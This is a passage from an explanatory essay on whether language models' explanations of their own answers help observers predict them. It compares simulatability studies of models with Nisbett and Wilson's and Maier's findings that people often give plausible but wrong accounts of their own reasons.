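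Some of the missing accuracy comes from randomness in the models' answers. If a model answers the same question differently on different occasions, no explanation can make it fully predictable. Mayne and colleagues estimated this limit for two models. For Gemma 3 27B, an observer who knew the model's usual answer to every question would have a gain of 91 percent. The gain they measured was 34.9 percent, so randomness accounts for only a small part of the shortfall.

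A good result on this test shows that an explanation contains information about what the model will do in nearby cases, but the explanation may not describe how the model does it. The same distinction applies between a surrogate's fidelity and its faithfulness. The story about carrying the 1 is an extreme example. Anyone who believes it will correctly predict that the model gives 85 for 47 plus 38, even though the story is false. The measured gain would be close to zero, however, because she could have predicted this without the story.

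The test can expose some false accounts that happen to fit. In the earlier example, where a bank's model rejects people because of their district, an observer who believes the reason is low income will wrongly predict a loan for a high earner from that district. But the test exposes this error only if the data include enough such people to affect the result. The test can also underrate true accounts, since even a complete list of a network's weights would not help an observer who could not follow it.

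The observers in this study were language models, and people seem to benefit less. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without and then with its explanation of an earlier answer. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, a gain of 14 correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

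Some of that confidence may have come from seeing the question again, since the explanation always came second. But participants' written comments suggest that the explanations also contributed. They helped when they gave a criterion that applied to the follow-up question. At other times, a convincing detail led a participant to drop a correct prediction. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred from this that the model would call police officers' work dangerous. Hong and Roth say that an explanation can help people predict a model without faithfully describing what happened inside it.

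Language models did much better in the same role, with weak judges gaining about 30 percentage points and strong ones 15. It made little difference whether the explanation was a chain of thought or a justification written after the answer.

### What people say about their own reasons

People are not always right about their own reasons either. The best-known evidence comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when asked for reasons. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have had an effect, virtually everybody denied it.

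The direct question distinguishes leaving out a cause from misreporting it, which hint tests do not do. The shoppers had only left out a cause until the researchers asked about it, and then they misreported it by denying it. Researchers could ask a language model a similar question after it has followed a hint, but they would have to treat a "yes" as cautiously as a "no".

In another study, Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorize word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later asked them to name things, including a detergent. The pairs raised the frequency of related answers, such as Tide, from 10 to 20 percent on average. Students almost never mentioned the pairs on their own and gave other reasons, such as that Tide was the best-known brand. When asked directly, about a third said the words had probably influenced them, but some of these students were probably just agreeing with the suggestion.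 Suppose 40 students learn a pair and 8 say Tide. If 4 of the 8 would have said it anyway, the pair influenced only 4. If 6 then report an influence, at least 2 of them are wrong. For one of the eight target words, the number of students who reported an influence was 2.4 times the researchers' estimate of how many had been influenced.

An older experiment by Norman Maier shows the same problem with reports that look correct. His subjects had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for them to reach both at once. After they had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and most of them soon thought of tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum. Slightly less than a third later said that his hint had helped. But some subjects had also seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which helped no one. All of these subjects credited the twirling and denied that the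 swinging cord had played a part.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually explain their judgements by working out what would plausibly cause them, rather than by looking inwards. Their explanations are correct when the real cause is also a plausible one. Similarly, Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the model has learned what a plausible explanation of addition looks like. That explanation would be true if the model happened to add that way.

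The evidence about people is disputed. Nisbett and Wilson admitted choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but added that their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that their review of earlier work was selective, and that participants may have said what the experiment seemed to call for. It also criticizes an important inference in their argument, that if observers who have only heard about a situation give the same explanations as the people in it, neither group is relying on inner knowledge. The explanations could also match because the participants looked inwards and the observers guessed well.

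Mayne and colleagues made a more informative comparison with language models, because they could measure whose explanation was better. They replaced each model's explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer, then measured again how much the explanations helped observers.

| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations |
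|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 percent | 31.2 percent |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 percent | 33.2 percent |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 percent | 31.7 percent |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 percent | 28.0 percent |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 percent | 30.2 percent |

Explanations from an outsider given only the question and the answer provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. The models' explanations were useful mostly because they contained a good guess about why anyone would give that answer, as Nisbett and Wilson would have expected. The models' own explanations were still better in every model family, by about 2 to 4 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that the models have privileged knowledge of themselves. Part of the advantage could come from access to the chain of thought, but the Gemma models, which do not write one, also had a small advantage.

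The comparison does not exclude a simpler possibility. A model may explain its own answers well because the same tendencies shape both the answers and the explanations, even if it has no access to how it reached the answers. Similarly, someone who shares your taste in films can often explain better than a stranger why you liked one, without knowing what went on in your head.
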